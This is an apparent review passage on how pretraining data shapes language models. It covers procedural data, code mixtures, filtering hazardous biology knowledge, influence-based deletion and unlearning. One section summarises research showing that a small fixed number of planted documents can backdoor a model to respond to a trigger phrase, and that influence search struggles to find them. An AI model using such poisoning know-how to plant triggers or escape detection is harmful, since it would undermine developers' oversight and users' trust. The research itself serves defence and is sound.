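Ruis and colleagues suggest, based on their study of arithmetic and slope questions, that pretraining data may not need to cover every possible case, and that good text demonstrating procedures across a variety of reasoning problems could be more effective. They did not train any models to test this. A direct test would train models on two equally large datasets, one with more solved cases and one with more explanations of method, and compare them on problems that appear in neither.

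Several experiments partly test whether models learn from individual cases or from procedures. The slope experiment with controlled training data showed that a model does not need to see every case. Cook and colleagues found that a model could learn to apply a function from its code alone, but only after training with worked examples of other functions. Worked examples were also essential in the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues. A worked example is both a case and a demonstration of a procedure, and Ruis and colleagues count text that applies a procedure as procedural, along with text that describes one. The results are therefore clearer evidence for the value of demonstrations than for the value of general descriptions.

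*Procedural Pretraining* tested a more extreme version, in which the procedures have no connection with any subject. It trained models first on short sequences of symbols generated from simple rules, then on ordinary text. Some sequences required the model to sort a list, reverse it, or merge two lists and leave out the repeats. Others were correctly nested brackets, or rows of zeros and ones in which each row follows from the one before.

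The benefits could be large for tiny models on artificial tasks. Early training on nested brackets raised accuracy at looking up one item in a list of 30 from 10 to 98 per cent. The best kind of data depended on the task, and the rows of zeros and ones were best for one form of addition. The benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which destroys the rule. Models with artificially sharpened attention did not show the benefit either, which counts against the idea that the early training merely gives the network a convenient starting state.

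The effect on real text was smaller but still considerable. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens, adding procedural data equal to 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training text lowered the loss on web text, code and mathematics. The models also reached the same loss as before with less of the original text, as the table shows.

| Text used after the procedural data | Share of the original text needed for the same loss (%) |
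|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 55 |
| Code (CodeParrot) | 67 |
| Mathematics (DeepMind-Math) | 86 |

The saving was smallest in mathematics, where it should have been largest if procedures mainly helped with reasoning. The early training may instead help a model with general operations that all text requires, such as keeping track of earlier tokens. Adding more procedural data did not reliably improve the results. These results support the idea that a small amount of text can have a wide effect even if it contains no answers. They don't show that a page explaining slopes is more useful than a page of slope problems, and it isn't known whether the savings would persist in models a hundred times larger.

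Ruis and colleagues found code among the documents that most influenced reasoning, so experiments with code are closer to the proposal. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a project on models with fewer than a billion parameters, left out one source of pretraining data at a time and measured the loss on collections of code, mathematics and general knowledge. It found that a collection of code helped with mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped with code. General web text mattered for all three.

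In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead found that standalone programs lowered scores on mathematical tests. The other study measured loss on mathematical text rather than test results.

The effect of code on reasoning also varies between tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures of pretraining data in which code made up 25, 35 or 45 per cent. More code went with better results on tests of school science and social reasoning, but worse results on physical reasoning. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it also went with worse results on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68), but slightly better results on a third such test (0.25). With only nine mixtures, correlations of this size can arise by chance, and according to the paper, results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

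Present evidence suggests that developers need to include demonstrations in the forms the model will encounter, but not every sum or every pair of points. This does not apply to facts. In the *MobileLLM-R1* experiments, Wikipedia contributed little to mathematics or code, but the models still needed it as a source of facts.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

Removing a subject puts the same ideas to work in reverse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model without knowledge of a hazardous area of biology. They measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions which experts had written as a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. Their filter worked in stages:

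1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple search flagged every training document with at least two of the terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this test and stayed in.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.4 per cent of the pretraining set.
4. In a milder version, they used the strict rule for most of pretraining. For its final stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and removed only those it judged to be on the subject. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

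They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they repeated a small part of the filtered data to keep the amount of training equal. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on the questions about the subject, but their general abilities showed no measurable decline. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text. Although filtering removed what the models would have recalled, they could still read and reason about information on the subject when it was in the prompt. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the information in the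 prompt.

This result is expected if general abilities depend on many documents and knowledge of a subject depends on comparatively few. Removing 8 per cent of the text barely affects a skill that the other 92 per cent also supports. Narrower removals have had less effect. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned the entities in particular facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by less than 4 points. A filter that removes every document with a subject's vocabulary also removes much of the indirect evidence, such as pages that use the terms without stating those facts, which helps explain why it has a larger effect.

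A filter broad enough to catch most unwanted documents also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of the unwanted documents, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was unwanted. It removed over 8 per cent of the training data, so about 4.5 per cent of the training data was harmless text that was lost. In an area such as biology, a model could lose legitimate knowledge this way, and a test of general ability would not detect the loss.

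One of two ways to reduce the waste is to filter smaller pieces of text, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. Its researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew where each fact came from, and found that the part of a document responsible for an answer was usually very small.

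Another approach is to keep the unwanted text in the training data but control where the model stores what it learns from it. Training on documents labelled as unwanted changes only a designated set of parameters, which developers can delete afterwards. Unlabelled documents on the same subject tend to affect the same parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites work in which such a method succeeded even when only half of the unwanted documents were labelled, a situation in which ordinary filtering fails.

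Missing information may be only part of the reason a filtered model relearns slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that filtering also changes how the rest of the model responds to further training.

### Small sets of documents with large effects

A behaviour can come from a very small part of a training set. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and others reported in 2025 that a small number of planted documents could make language models respond to a particular phrase in an unwanted way. Larger models trained on much more text needed about as many of these documents as smaller models did, so the documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data.

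This appears to conflict with the *Hubble* experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which models memorised inserted passages less well when the training set was larger but the number of copies stayed the same. The results may differ because a simple response to a rare phrase is easier to learn than the exact wording of a passage. Nothing else in the training data contradicts the response, so adding more ordinary text does little to weaken it.

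The finding means that a document's share of the training data is a poor guide to its effect. It also shows a limit of searching by influence, because ranking documents requires a query, and nobody can write the right query without suspecting which phrase triggers the behaviour. A search of a small sample of the training data could also miss all the responsible documents.

### Deleting the top-ranked documents

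Deleting the documents with the highest influence should work best when only a few documents contain the information and the search covers all of them. For example, removing the memorised photographs from CIFAR-100 sharply lowered accuracy on similar test images, most of which had depended on a single photograph. Deletion should also work for a private detail that appears on only one web page. If the page has near-duplicates, they all have to be deleted too, but as the regression example shows, it is possible that none of them ranks highly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that, in practice, adding redundant documents consistently made the sources of a fact harder to trace.

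Deletion can also work on a pattern spread across many documents if enough text is removed. Dai and colleagues had to remove 60,000 sentences to damage one grammatical skill, and other skills were barely affected. For arithmetic or calculating slopes, removing the ten or even the thousand most influential pages should have little effect, because thousands of others demonstrate the same method. Removing a whole kind of text is more promising, but the text that replaces it also affects the result.

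Removing more training documents does not always eliminate an unwanted behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others (2025), who used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed to toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent, but also raised perplexity by 21 per cent and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 13 per cent.

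Some documents scored highly because they shared common words such as "the" and "of" with the toxic prompts, or because they contained a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text. Coalson and others therefore subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic prompts and looked for places where several high-scoring tokens occurred close together. They kept all the documents but trained the model to avoid predicting those tokens, which made up about 2 per cent of the text. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

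Tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones. But all the models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the method would find the right tokens in a new collection. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a simple classifier for toxic words, which would take far less computation.

Deleting documents from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on them. Retraining is the only sure way to remove their effect, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Developers can instead use unlearning methods, which adjust the trained model to suppress what it learned. Matlin and colleagues note that the suppressed knowledge can return after the model trains on unrelated facts, and that the adjustment can damage related knowledge.
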